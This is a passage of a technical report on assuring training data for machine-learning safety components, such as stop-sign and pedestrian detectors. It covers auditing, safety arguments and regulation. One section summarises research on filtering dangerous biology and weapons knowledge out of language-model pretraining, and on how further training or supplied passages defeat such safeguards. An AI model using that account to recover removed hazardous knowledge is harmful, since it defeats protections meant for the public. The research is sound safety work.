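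Proofs about a dataset's contents match data requirements most closely. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023) aims to prove that the share of records with a given attribute meets a required value. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to the data and weights, proves that training connects them, and then answers auditors' questions about them. In principle, an auditor could ask how many covered signs are in each band without seeing the images.

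Even with a proof of training, the result of the check would depend on the tags being correct. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes that proofs of training generally assume the committed dataset is authentic, and it excludes forged datasets from the attacks it considers. Someone therefore has to inspect the images and labels first, and the commitment in the proof has to match the dataset they inspected.

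| Evidence | Relies on | Cost and maturity | Mistakes | Deceit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | The signer's knowledge and honesty | Almost free | Catches few | Discourages it at most |
| Bill of materials | Whoever or whatever fills it in | Low; standard formats, often thin contents | Catches many if the training program fills it in | Little protection |
| Build attestation | The platform's operator and signing key | Low to run; training platforms are prototypes | Catches most wrong versions | Good protection if the supplier doesn't control the platform |
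| Retraining | Known starting weights and repeatable training | A full training run; practical for small models | Catches most | Strong protection if the results match exactly |
| Record of every step with random repeats | Known starting state and a signing program nobody can forge | Up to 19% more training time; research software | Catches most | Strong, except for a few altered steps |
| Zero-knowledge proof | An authentic dataset and sound cryptography | Usually very high; research software | Catches most | Strong for the calculation, none for false labels |

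A team that trains its own detector should start with a manifest for each split, a hash that the training program calculates itself, and a log from the data loader. These take little effort and protect against mistakes. If the detector comes from a supplier, the vehicle maker can ask for the same records, but the supplier could have invented them. For a measure against a severe hazard, a clause that lets an independent assessor retrain the model is worth adding to the contract. The supplier then has to preserve the data, code and starting weights needed for retraining, which is much harder to arrange after the model is finished.

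## Testing whether the data measure changed the model's behaviour

Even if the records prove that a team trained its detector on 300 covered stop signs, the detector may have learned nothing useful from them. The signs may have been less than 1% of the images, or they may have looked like bushes at low resolution.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a measure that was present in the training data but didn't work. O'Brien and colleagues wanted language models with little knowledge of dangerous biology, so they added documents containing false information about it to the training data. Training on these documents often raised the models' scores on questions about the subject. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

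Good behaviour is also weak evidence that a measure is present. SMIRK's component found nearly all the children in its verification data, although its training data contained none. A model can even give the right answer for reasons unrelated to the object. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested how well networks recognised speed-limit signs in increasing haze. Haze seemed to have almost no effect on the recognition of one of the seven signs, because the two best networks gave that sign as their answer even for a picture of solid haze with no sign in it.

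A team can connect a data measure with the model's behaviour by testing the model in the hazardous condition, comparing versions trained with and without the measure, or estimating which training examples influenced a result.

### Slice tests

A slice test runs the finished model on examples that share a hazardous condition and applies a separate pass limit to them. The slice should use the same definition as the data requirement. For the covered signs, it should use the same three bands of obscuration and count signs instead of frames.

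The team also needs a comparison slice of uncovered signs at similar distances and in similar light. If the detector misses 12% of covered signs and 11% of comparable uncovered ones, the covering is not the main problem, and more pictures of covered signs probably won't help much.

A better slice score can come from something other than data. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial snow to images of stop signs, the miss rate of their sign recogniser rose from 3.33% to 32.6%. They then added a monitor that rejects unfamiliar images, and the miss rate on the remaining images was 7.9%, although no snowy images had been added to the training data. The rejected images still contain signs, so the car needs a safe response when the monitor rejects an image.

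### SMIRK's occluded pedestrians

SMIRK's data requirement DAT-COM-REQ6 calls for different levels of occlusion that give partial views of pedestrians crossing the road. The table shows how the detector performed on the internal test images without the safety cage.

| Images with a pedestrian | Number | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occluded | 778 | 169 | 78.3% |
| All others | 134,361 | 22 | 99.98% |
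| Total | 135,139 | 191 | 99.86% |

The detector was about 1,300 times as likely to miss an occluded pedestrian as any other. It still met the requirement to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, because it missed 173 pedestrians in 61,845 images, or 0.28%. If it had missed every occluded pedestrian, including the 609 it found, the total would have been 782, or 1.3%, and it would still have passed. Passing is therefore no evidence that the occlusion measure worked.

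The independent test gave a similar result. The detector missed 165 of 1,031 occluded pedestrians in the verification data, a recall of 84%. It also missed 165 pedestrians within 50 metres, which suggests that the two groups are the same. Adding the safety cage increased the number of occluded pedestrians missed to 226 and reduced recall to 78%.

Borg and colleagues recorded the lower scores in their log of erroneous behaviour and called them expected, since occlusion is known to make object detection harder. That explanation is fair, but someone still has to decide whether a 22% miss rate is acceptable. SMIRK has no limit for this slice, and the independent testers concluded that the component met all its requirements.

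The slice consists of pedestrians whose box touches the edge of the picture. SMIRK's ODD contains no parked cars or other objects to stand behind, so the slice tests people who are partly outside the picture. A pedestrian whose legs are hidden by a car looks quite different, so the 78% is weak evidence of how often the detector would find one.

The slice also isn't divided into levels by how much of the pedestrian is visible, although the data requirement asks for levels. A person with one hand outside the picture counts the same as a person with only one hand inside it. The model may be unable to detect the second person, but it would be worrying if it missed the first. The simulator labels every visible pixel of the pedestrian, so the team could divide the slice into bands by comparing the visible area with the same figure's full area at that distance.

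In this ODD, the misses may do little harm. In all 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK began to brake at the first possible frame. It avoided a collision in 23 of them, and in the other two the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. A detector that misses somebody at the edge of the picture often has another chance to detect them a moment later. It might not have that chance on a street with parked vans, so a team that extended SMIRK's ODD to such streets could not reuse this evidence.

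### The stop-sign detector in haze

Hawkins aims for the stop-sign detector to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The evidence is the test in which the selected model kept the required mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

The test uses DeepCert, a 2021 tool from Paterson and colleagues, which blends every pixel with the haze colour in the same proportion, regardless of how far the object is from the camera. At a level of 0.5, each pixel is half original image and half haze colour.

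Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. With the standard fog formula, the haze level of an object at distance d is 1 − e^(−β × d), where β is about 3 divided by the visibility. The level is therefore 0.5 at a distance of

d = ln(2) ÷ β ≈ 0.23 × visibility.

| Visibility | Distance at which a sign's haze level is 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 350 m | 81 m |
| 150 m | 35 m |
| 50 m | 12 m |

SR1 requires the detector to find signs within 80 metres. Even if artificial haze is as difficult for the detector as fog, the test supports this requirement only when visibility is about 350 metres or more. When visibility is 150 metres, the haze level doesn't fall to 0.5 until the car is 35 metres from the sign. A car at 70 km/h that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 38 metres to stop, so on this evidence it would have to drive more slowly in such fog.

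Several other questions affect how much the result is worth:

- **Realism.** Paterson and colleagues call the haze level a proxy for density and note that realistic haze needs a more complex model. Uniform haze has no glow around headlights, for example.
- **The model.** Their published experiments used pictures of speed-limit signs, cropped to 32 by 32 pixels, so the networks never had to find a sign in a street. One of these networks is called 3B, and Hawkins's selected detector is "Model 3b". An assessor should confirm that the haze curve comes from the detector that will be in the car.
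- **Independence.** Hawkins's developers used simple mathematical models to add fog to their data. If they used the same formula for training and testing, the test may mostly show that the detector learned the formula.
- **The human driver.** An mAP of 0.90 doesn't show how well people do. The team could show the same hazy images to drivers and count the signs they miss.

Good results at one haze level also don't guarantee good results at lower levels. DeepCert can use formal verification to prove that a network gives the right answer at every level up to a limit. Paterson and colleagues tried this on 30 images with two small networks, and the proofs gave the same limits as ordinary testing.

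### Training with and without the measure

SMIRK's detector found 78% of occluded pedestrians in the internal test, but a detector trained without any partial views might have found 40%, or it might also have found 78%. To learn how much the measure contributed, a team can run a controlled experiment:

1. Make two versions of the training split. One contains the measure, and the other has the same number of ordinary examples in its place.
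2. Train several models on each version, using different random seeds, which determine the random choices made in training. Keep all other settings the same.
3. Test every model on the same hazardous slice, using examples that none of them saw in training.
4. Compare the difference between the two groups with the variation inside each group.
5. Test the other slices too, in case the measure made something worse.

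Suppose five models trained without the extra covered signs miss 11%, 12%, 13%, 14% and 16% of the covered signs in the test, and five models trained with the extra signs miss 7%, 8%, 9%, 10% and 12%. The averages are 13.2% and 9.2%, and a 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about 1.2 to 6.8 percentage points. The measure probably helped, though how much is unclear. A team that trained only one model of each kind might have got 11% without the extra signs and 12% with them, and concluded that the signs made the model slightly worse.

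Even comparing three models trained with the measure to three trained without it can be informative. If the measure had no effect, the three trained with it would have a 1 in 20 chance of being the best three of the six.

Published experiments often have only one model for each version of the data. O'Brien and colleagues released one language model for each combination of filters. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the unfiltered model scored 47% and one of the filtered models scored 54%. Removing biology documents seems unlikely to have made the model so much better at this. Random choices in training or the documents that replaced the filtered ones could explain the difference, but it's impossible to tell which from one model of each kind.

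The training sets in the first step need to be the same size because a model may improve simply by seeing more data. Starting weights can also affect the result. If the truck network behind the stop-sign detector had already learned to recognise covered signs, both groups would do well, and the experiment would correctly show that the new pictures added little benefit. This would not mean that covered signs are unnecessary in training.

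Borg and colleagues report an informal version of such an experiment, in which they found that adding images of cylinders to SMIRK's development data was "essential" for the detector to distinguish pedestrians from plain shapes. They give no figures, and they judged the effect on validation images where the only plain shape was also a cylinder. The cylinders may well have helped, but without the safety cage the detector still produced too many false detections on the internal test data, which contains unfamiliar cones and spheres instead.

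Mohamed and Huang's experiments with synthetic fog showed that targeted data can have unexpected effects on a model's performance in other conditions, or even in the condition it is meant for. For the covered stop signs, the most important side effect to check is whether the detector has started reporting signs behind low branches where there are none.

### Estimating which examples mattered

Data attribution estimates how much individual training examples contributed to a particular output. The most direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes. Doing this for each of 41,600 images would take 41,600 training runs, so researchers use approximations.

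One approximation uses gradients. An image's gradient lists, for each weight in the network, how much the loss on that image would change if the weight increased slightly. Training on an image moves the weights a small step against its gradient, which changes the loss on a test image by approximately

−η × (g₁ · g₂),

where η is the learning rate, g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the training and test images, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If the gradients point in similar directions, training on the first image reduces the error on the second. A team that has saved the weights at several points in training can add up these effects for each image, using the data loader's log to find out when the model saw it.

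Influence functions, a related method, estimate how the finished model would differ if one training example had counted slightly more or less. They also account for the curvature of the loss around the final weights.

Suppose the detector finds a covered sign in the test data. The 300 added images are 0.7% of the training set, so on average fewer than one would appear by chance among the 100 training images that most influenced this detection. If 30 of the 100 are added images, the added images probably helped the detector find the sign. If most of the 100 show uncovered signs from the same street, the detector may have recognised the street, and the team should check for leakage between the training and test data.

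The estimates can be unreliable for large networks because the formulas rely on small changes, while training involves many thousands of steps. They can also understate the combined effect of similar examples. Removing one of 300 covered signs may change nothing because the model can learn the same thing from the other 299, even though removing all 300 would double the miss rate. Attribution is useful for choosing which groups of images to test, but the team should confirm an important result by retraining without the group.

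### When the measure is to remove data

Some data measures require the team to remove data, such as DR2 in the stop-sign example, which excludes signs not found on UK roads. The evidence on removal is more detailed for language models, because researchers have filtered dangerous knowledge out of their training data and measured the effect.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to remove "proxy" knowledge, meaning facts that are fairly harmless themselves but related to biological weapons. Their first filter flagged any document that contained at least two of 6,178 listed scientific terms. In the strict version, they deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. In a milder version, they used a small language model to classify the documents flagged in the final training stage and kept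 those classified as harmless.

On a labelled test set, the word list caught 98% of the proxy documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were proxy documents. This is a reasonable trade-off if missing a dangerous document is much worse than losing a harmless one. The table shows the effect on the models. Random guessing would score 25% on both biology tests.

| Filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, each answer scored separately | General tests, average |
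|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list in both stages | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with review in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filters lowered one of the two biology scores to about the level of guessing. The other score stayed about 10 points above that level, so these results don't show that the model has no knowledge of the subject.

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, ran a similar experiment. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained pairs of models with and without the filter on the same number of examples. The score on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the filter removed

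(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on the tests of useful abilities.

The experiment also showed that a filter's accuracy can be a poor guide to its effect. Chen and colleagues compared classifiers on artificial documents using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. The best classifier scored 0.96, and a cheaper one, which they used to scan the whole dataset, scored 0.94. When they added the best classifier as a second step, the model's score on harmful questions rose slightly above that of the unfiltered model. They suggest this probably happened because real documents differ from the artificial ones.

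A team can prove that the training data contains 300 covered signs by producing the 300 pictures, but to prove that it contains no foreign signs, the team has to account for every picture. A missing entry in the data loader's log also matters more when proving absence, because it can hide a foreign sign. When counting covered signs, a missing entry can only make the number look too low.

Inspecting a random sample of a large dataset can leave many dangerous documents undetected. Suppose a language model's training data has 400 million documents, and inspectors find nothing dangerous in a sample of 3,000. By the zero-failure formula, up to 0.1% of the documents, or 400,000, could still be dangerous. To show that fewer than 1,000 are dangerous, the inspectors would have to read about 1.2 million documents without finding a dangerous one.

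A team can estimate how many dangerous documents its filter missed. If the filter catches 98% of them and has removed 100,000, about 2,000 remain. This assumes that the documents used to test the filter resemble those in the dataset. Because almost all their labelled documents were scientific papers, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles. Chen and colleagues report manually reviewing documents that their filter flagged. Such a review can find harmless documents that the filter would remove, but not dangerous ones that it missed.

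Testing the model for missing knowledge is difficult too. A wrong answer may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that the question didn't elicit it. A model can also answer correctly without the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original biology test, so they left out questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone.

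The researchers also compared filtering with "circuit breaking", a method that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of dangerous text. A model trained on unfiltered data and then treated this way did about as badly on ordinary tests of dangerous biology as the filtered models, so an assessor could not have told from those scores alone which model had never seen the documents. When the researchers trained the models further on unrelated Wikipedia text, the treated model quickly recovered its knowledge, while the filtered models did not.

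The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biology text. This is strong evidence that filtering did more than hide the knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks might extract more.

Filtering may work less well on general behaviour than on specific facts. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) filtered harmful and toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues tested versions of one of the resulting models and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to retrain for harmful behaviour. They hypothesise that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can learn to be rude or to comply with a harmful request without precise knowledge.

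Even a successful removal may not control the hazard once the model is in use. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it and answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when they both trained the models further on biology text and gave them such a passage.

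## Building the safety argument and auditing it

By this stage the team has requirements, counts, label inspections, training records and test results. The safety argument links each claim to the files that support it, so that an assessor does not have to work out the links. An audit checks whether the files support the claims.

Teams often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the notation. A GSN diagram starts with a claim, called a goal, such as "the detector meets its safety requirements". A strategy explains how a goal breaks down into smaller goals. The splitting continues until a piece of evidence, called a solution, can directly support each of the smallest goals. Other boxes hold context, assumptions and justifications, and a small diamond marks a goal that still needs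 support.

A safety argument's diagram can look complete when the argument isn't, because each solution in it is only the name of a document. SMIRK's published data argument consists of a diagram and a list of nine documents, so a reader has to read those documents to check whether they support the claims.

### The AMLAS data argument

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) provides a ready-made pattern for the data. The top claim, G3.1, is that the data used to develop and verify the model is sufficient. It has two branches:

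- G3.2: the data requirements are sufficient to make it possible to develop a model that meets its safety requirements.
- G3.3: the data meets those requirements. This branch splits into relevance (G3.4), completeness (G3.5), accuracy (G3.6) and balance (G3.7).

The word "possible" in G3.2 is deliberate, since the guidance accepts that data alone can't guarantee a safe model.

These claims rely on four documents. The list of data requirements is the context for the whole argument. A justification report, based on expert review or statistical analysis, supports G3.2. The data generation log records the decisions the team made while collecting, processing and augmenting the data. The validation results support each of the four property claims.

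The validation results must also include a justification for any discrepancy between the data and a requirement. The guidance gives the example of a young child crossing in front of a fast car, which is impractical to record. This is reasonable, but a dataset can then fail a requirement and still support the claim, so an auditor should read the discrepancies first.

The pattern applies to the development, internal test and verification data, and the validation results must show that each set meets the requirements. On a strict reading, SMIRK does not meet this condition, because its data requirements call for every type of pedestrian in the operational design domain (ODD), and only the three sets combined contain them all.

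The pattern also has no separate claim that the team trained the model on the files it checked. The table adds this claim and fills in the argument for covered stop signs. It assumes that the team has since found the 133 signs that the third band was missing.

| Claim | For covered stop signs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient data (G3.1) | The data is sufficient to develop and verify a detector that finds covered signs as SR1 requires | The claims below |
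| Sufficient requirements (G3.2) | 300 different signs in each band, plus similar scenes without a sign, make such a detector possible | Justification report: the miss rate barely falls beyond 300 signs |
| Relevance (G3.4) | The signs are British and look as they would through the car's camera | Camera comparison; record of foreign signs removed |
| Completeness (G3.5) | The training split has at least 300 signs in each band | Counts of 514, 305 and 300 |
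| Accuracy (G3.6) | Every covered sign has a box that includes its hidden part | Inspection of all 1,119 signs |
| Balance (G3.7) | Low branches appear about as often without a sign as with one | Count of both kinds of scene |
| Same data (added) | Training on version 7 of the dataset produced this model file | Hashes written by the training program; data loader's log |

The verification data has its own requirements, so it needs its own table.

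### The auditor's procedure

*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC, 2022) points out that training data encodes requirements only implicitly, so nobody can review them directly. An auditor has to follow links and examine samples instead.

**Forwards.** The auditor should choose the hazard, because a team that chooses will probably offer its best-documented one.

1. Find the hazard in the hazard analysis, and the safety requirement that controls it.
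2. Follow the link to the data requirement, and decide what would count as a pass before looking at the result.
3. Open the report of the check, and note the split and the hash of the dataset.
4. Compare that hash with the one the training program recorded.
5. Compare the hash of the trained model with that of the file in the vehicle, allowing for any recorded compression.

If the team checked version 7 of the dataset but trained on version 6, the audit will go smoothly until the fourth step.

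The links need unique identifiers. In their diagram of the data argument, Paterson and colleagues label the two branches G2.2 and G2.3, which already label other claims in their requirements argument. In SMIRK's safety case, the learning argument has the letter T, which belongs to the data argument. These slips do little harm in a paper, but in a project with thousands of links they could lead an auditor to the wrong evidence.

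The auditor next works backwards, drawing items at random from the data loader's log and asking which requirement each one serves. If at least 5% of the items serve none, a sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including one of them. Most images will serve a general requirement, such as DR4, which calls for an equal number of samples for each sign. An image that serves no requirement may be left over from another project or belong in the test data.

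A random sample can easily miss small groups. Only 0.23% of SMIRK's development images contain a cylinder, so 59 random images have about a 13% chance of including one. An auditor who traced a cylinder image back to its requirement would find that the requirement, which calls for negative examples, is missing from the traceability matrix. It is therefore worth also picking a few items from each rare group.

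The auditor should also pick some recordings that never reached training and ask why. The auditor can do this only if the team has kept the raw data, as SCSC recommends in its 2022 objectives.

The easiest check to rerun is the arithmetic. In SMIRK's verification results with the safety cage, Borg and colleagues list 50,402 images of children found and 294 missed within 80 metres, and 12,803 found and 4,035 missed beyond that. Two additions give totals of 63,205 found and 4,329 missed, but the table's total row has 63,360 and 4,174. The error doesn't affect any requirement, and another table has the correct totals.

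For a full rerun, the auditor should write a new script from the text of the requirement, because reusing the team's script would repeat any mistakes in that script. New annotators should also remeasure a sample of the data. Suppose they measure 50 of the 305 signs in the middle band and find that three belong in other bands. If the same 6% error rate applied to the whole band, about 287 signs would remain, fewer than the required 300. Some signs in the neighbouring bands may belong in the middle one, so the auditor should also sample those bands before deciding that the requirement has failed.

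### Signs of trouble

| Sign | Example | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence on the wrong split | 12.5% of SMIRK's pedestrians are children, but none are in the training data | The figure for the training split |
| A count without a tagging error rate | A tagger reports 585 images of heavy rain, of which about 88 are real | A sample checked by hand |
| A check older than the dataset | The team counted covered signs in March and deleted near-copies in April | A new count |
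| A requirement reworded after it failed | "300 different signs" becomes "300 images of signs" | Every earlier version, with the reason for the change and who approved it |
| Several requirements with identical links | SMIRK's four robustness requirements all link to the same seven data requirements | The reason for each link |

SMIRK's limit on sequences with missed pedestrians is looser in the results than in the specification. A change like this doesn't prove dishonesty. It could be a slip, and auditors can check the project's public version history to find out.

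Rewording a requirement can also improve it. Hawkins's wording of SR2 is ambiguous, whereas Paterson and colleagues clearly require the probability of a false detection to be below 1% in each frame. An auditor needs to know why the team changed the wording and whether it did so before or after seeing the result.

The term "verification data" should also be questioned because its meaning varies between documents. AMLAS requires the team to hide this data from the developers, but under the definition in SCSC's 2022 objectives, it may overlap with the data the developers use.

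### What formal inspection added to SMIRK

The evidence that SMIRK's data requirements are sufficient is the record of a Fagan inspection, a formal document review method from the 1970s. Borg and colleagues held two, one on the system requirements and one on the data specification. They gave reviewers a checklist and assigned each one a perspective based on their expertise. The reviewers worked alone for two weeks, then met to go through the whole document and compare findings. The lead authors made the corrections, and the reviewers who had raised each problem confirmed that it was solved.

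The team also used the overlap between reviewers' findings to estimate how much work remained, much as one can estimate the number of missed stop signs by comparing two lists of labels.

Borg and colleagues attribute only two additions to an inspection, both of them safety requirements that came from inspecting the system requirements. One requires the component to identify pedestrians whatever their size, and the other whatever their appearance. The size requirement proved useful because the independent testers later connected it with the detector's weaker results for distant children.

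Borg and colleagues don't describe any specific change that resulted from inspecting the data specification. The version they approved afterwards still required "different levels" of occlusion without defining them, and its matrix still lacked a column for negative examples. Passing a formal inspection is therefore weak evidence for G3.2 unless the auditor can see what the reviewers looked for and found. The justification report should also contain some analysis, such as the experiment behind the figure of 300 signs.

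### Do safety arguments encourage confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, and others object that people asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In his official 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe, treated the work largely as paperwork, and missed the dangers that led to the fire.

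A data argument is vulnerable to the same bias. SCSC's GSN standard includes a method for building an argument upwards from available evidence. The method is practical when the evidence already exists, but a team that relies on it could end up claiming only what it has already checked.

One reply is to record the reasons to doubt each claim. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for a British defence laboratory, call these reasons defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a recount that finds only 280 signs. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as two annotators who agree because they both learned the same wrong rule. Bloomfield and colleagues include personal bias among the possible sources of doubt, and suggest trying to refute the claim by building a counter-case.

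For the covered signs, the team could record these doubts:

- The 300 signs in a band may come from a handful of streets.
- The verification data may not resemble the roads where the car will drive.
- The detector may have learned to recognise branches instead of signs.

Each doubt then needs evidence that resolves it, such as a count of locations for the first. Without that evidence, the doubt stays in the argument, where the assessor can see it. The 2021 version of GSN has symbols for such challenges.

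A biased team might still record only the doubts it knows how to answer, so outsiders should contribute doubts too. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops for this purpose with defence staff and experts from the United States and Germany.

Independent review helps too, but SMIRK shows its limits. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the model led the verification, yet they concluded that the component met every requirement, including the one with two different limits. The project also largely removed the records of who had contributed what, because the partner companies were very worried about liability, so it is hard for an outsider to judge how independent each contributor was. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens their work.

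The Nimrod case shows that bias can defeat a safety case, but the evidence that the remedies work is mostly anecdotal, such as the two requirements that SMIRK's reviewers added. Bloomfield and colleagues left the evaluation of their approach to later work. A team can gather some evidence of its own by planting errors in a copy of the argument, such as an outdated count or a figure for the wrong split, and seeing how many the reviewers find.

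### What to repeat after a change

A safety argument applies to one version of the data and one model. When something changes, the team should repeat every check that used it, then every check that used the results of those checks. This rule covers most changes, but the team can apply it only if they have recorded what each check used, including the dataset's hash and the versions of the requirement and the script. If nobody can tell whether a change affects a check, the team should repeat the check.

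| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Adding data | Proportions, leakage checks, proof that something is absent, overall label error rate | Minimum counts; inspections of the old labels |
| Deleting data | Minimum counts, proportions, estimated label error rates | Leakage checks; proof that something is absent |
| Correcting labels | Label error rates, counts that depend on the labels, scores if the test labels changed | Leakage checks |
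| Retraining the model | All test results; the link between the data and the model | Checks of the unchanged dataset |
| Compressing the model for the vehicle | Test results | Checks of the dataset; the training record |
| Finding a new hazard in use | The claim that the requirements are sufficient | Checks against the existing requirements |

Changing the dataset doesn't invalidate the evidence for a model already on the road, provided the team keeps the old version of the data, but that evidence no longer applies to the next model.

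New data needs its own label inspection. Suppose a team has checked a dataset of 50,000 labels, then adds 5,000, of which 5% are wrong. If the team samples 299 labels from the combined dataset, it has about a 26% chance of finding no errors, because the new labels are only a small part of the data. It would almost certainly find errors if it drew all 299 from the new batch.

Label corrections can matter more than they seem to. The AMLAS guidance cites a study in which a model for eye scans made 30% fewer errors after the labels changed. The original labels were the majority vote of three specialists, and the new ones came from the same specialists discussing their disagreements.

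A compressed model needs new tests because compression stores its weights less precisely. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues repeat the verification on the vehicle's own hardware.

Retraining also gradually uses up the verification data. Suppose a detector misses eight covered signs in the independent test, and the testers show them to the developers, who add them to the training data. The next model will probably find those eight, but this doesn't show that it has become better at finding covered signs. The AMLAS guidance requires hiding the verification data from the developers for this reason. Once the developers have seen an example, the testers should replace it.

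Changes in a learned component are often hard to trace back to a requirement. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest compensating with more testing, including regression tests, which check that performance hasn't declined elsewhere. They also warn that not updating a system can be the greater risk, for example after someone finds a critical flaw. In that case the team could release the new model to a few vehicles first, and the safety argument should list the outstanding checks.

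A hazard discovered in use affects the argument at a higher level, because the data may meet every requirement and still be inadequate. Paterson and colleagues describe software that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. In use, it sometimes detected cancer correctly but marked too little of the tissue on its map. Nobody had identified this hazard during design, so recounting the existing data would not have helped, and the team went back to the hazard analysis.

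### A fault answered with new training data

Vehicle recalls usually describe the remedy as a software update, which doesn't show whether the training data changed. Waymo's school-bus recall is an example. Face analysis provides a clearer case, though not a safety recall. In their 2018 study *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photo. Microsoft's system was wrong for 20.8% of darker-skinned women and for none of the lighter-skinned men.

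Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it had expanded and revised its training data and improved the classifier. It published the reduction in error rates, but not the dataset or a count of the images it had added. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August, the error rate for darker-skinned women was about 1.5%.

The repeat test came from outside Microsoft and is good evidence that the system improved. The only evidence that Microsoft changed the data is its own statement. Because the company changed the classifier at the same time, the test can't show how much of the improvement came from the data. An auditor would have needed counts by skin tone and gender for the old and new training splits, a record linking the new split to the released model, and a version of the new classifier trained on the old data.

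## What regulators ask for in road transport, aviation and medicine

An outside auditor can see the records behind a data measure only if the developer agrees or a rule requires it. As of December 2026, the most detailed texts on training data are voluntary or don't apply yet, while the binding rules mostly require manufacturers to show that the whole product is safe.

### Road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800 requires a link between dataset requirements and AI safety requirements, but compliance is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which it can issue faster than a full standard. Under ISO's rules, such a document lasts three years and can be extended once, for up to three more, before ISO must convert it into another kind of standard or withdraw it. The first decision is due by December 2027, so a project that runs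 beyond that date may have to adapt to changes.

Type approval is the official permission a manufacturer needs to sell a type of vehicle. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), amended in March 2026 by *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, is the binding text for fully automated vehicles in the EU. It covers vehicles that drive in a predefined area, on a fixed route between hubs, or in automated valet parking. National approval authorities, or technical services working for them, do the assessment.

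The 2022 regulation defines operational safety to include hazards from false and missed detections, so it covers a missed stop sign. Its examples of critical conditions include heavy rain and low sun shining into cameras. Manufacturers must describe how they selected their test scenarios and the "means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined" (ADS stands for automated driving system). For a neural network, a good answer to the second item would describe the training data. But that item's wording doesn't specify which data split to describe or how to show that the model learned from it.

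On 24 June 2026, the UN forum on vehicle regulations voted for rules with a wider scope, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One of them, provisionally numbered UN Regulation 185, provides for type approval. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

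Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers will have to show that their automated driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, using a safety management system and a safety case, which the authority reviews. Under a parallel global regulation, authorities may also require demonstrations, audits or more testing, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

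The argument about covered stop signs would fit well into such a safety case, but it is less clear how much of it an authority will expect to see or could judge. *Proposal to establish an informal working group*, from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the vehicle forum, notes that approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI.

The resulting group is still working on one. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises the group's draft list of risks from April 2026, which includes data management as one of five life-cycle stages. In May, UNECE's *Proposal for "Challenges of AI Implementation"* (2026) added recommended requirements for datasets, test criteria and thresholds. The group's formal document is due in June 2027, according to UNECE's *Report of the 10th (July 2026) session* (2026). WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, has written a more specific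 draft, *Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems* (2025).

The automated driving rules don't cover driver assistance, so a product based on SMIRK would fall under other regulations. The main one for emergency braking is UN Regulation 152, which relies largely on track tests. These tests show whether the car brakes for a dummy, but not which pedestrians were in the training data.

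### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more specific about data, although its AI texts aren't binding yet. The main one is issue 02 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024. It covers AI that assists people or works with them. EASA describes the paper's objectives as usable but not definitive, and can refer to them in individual certification projects, so an applicant may have to deal with them before they become law.

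Applicants first assess the safety of the system and define the conditions in which the learned component will operate. They then set quality requirements for the data's origin, labels, completeness and representativeness, and for the independence of the training and test sets. They should also be able to trace data through the pipeline and control the versions of everything used in development.

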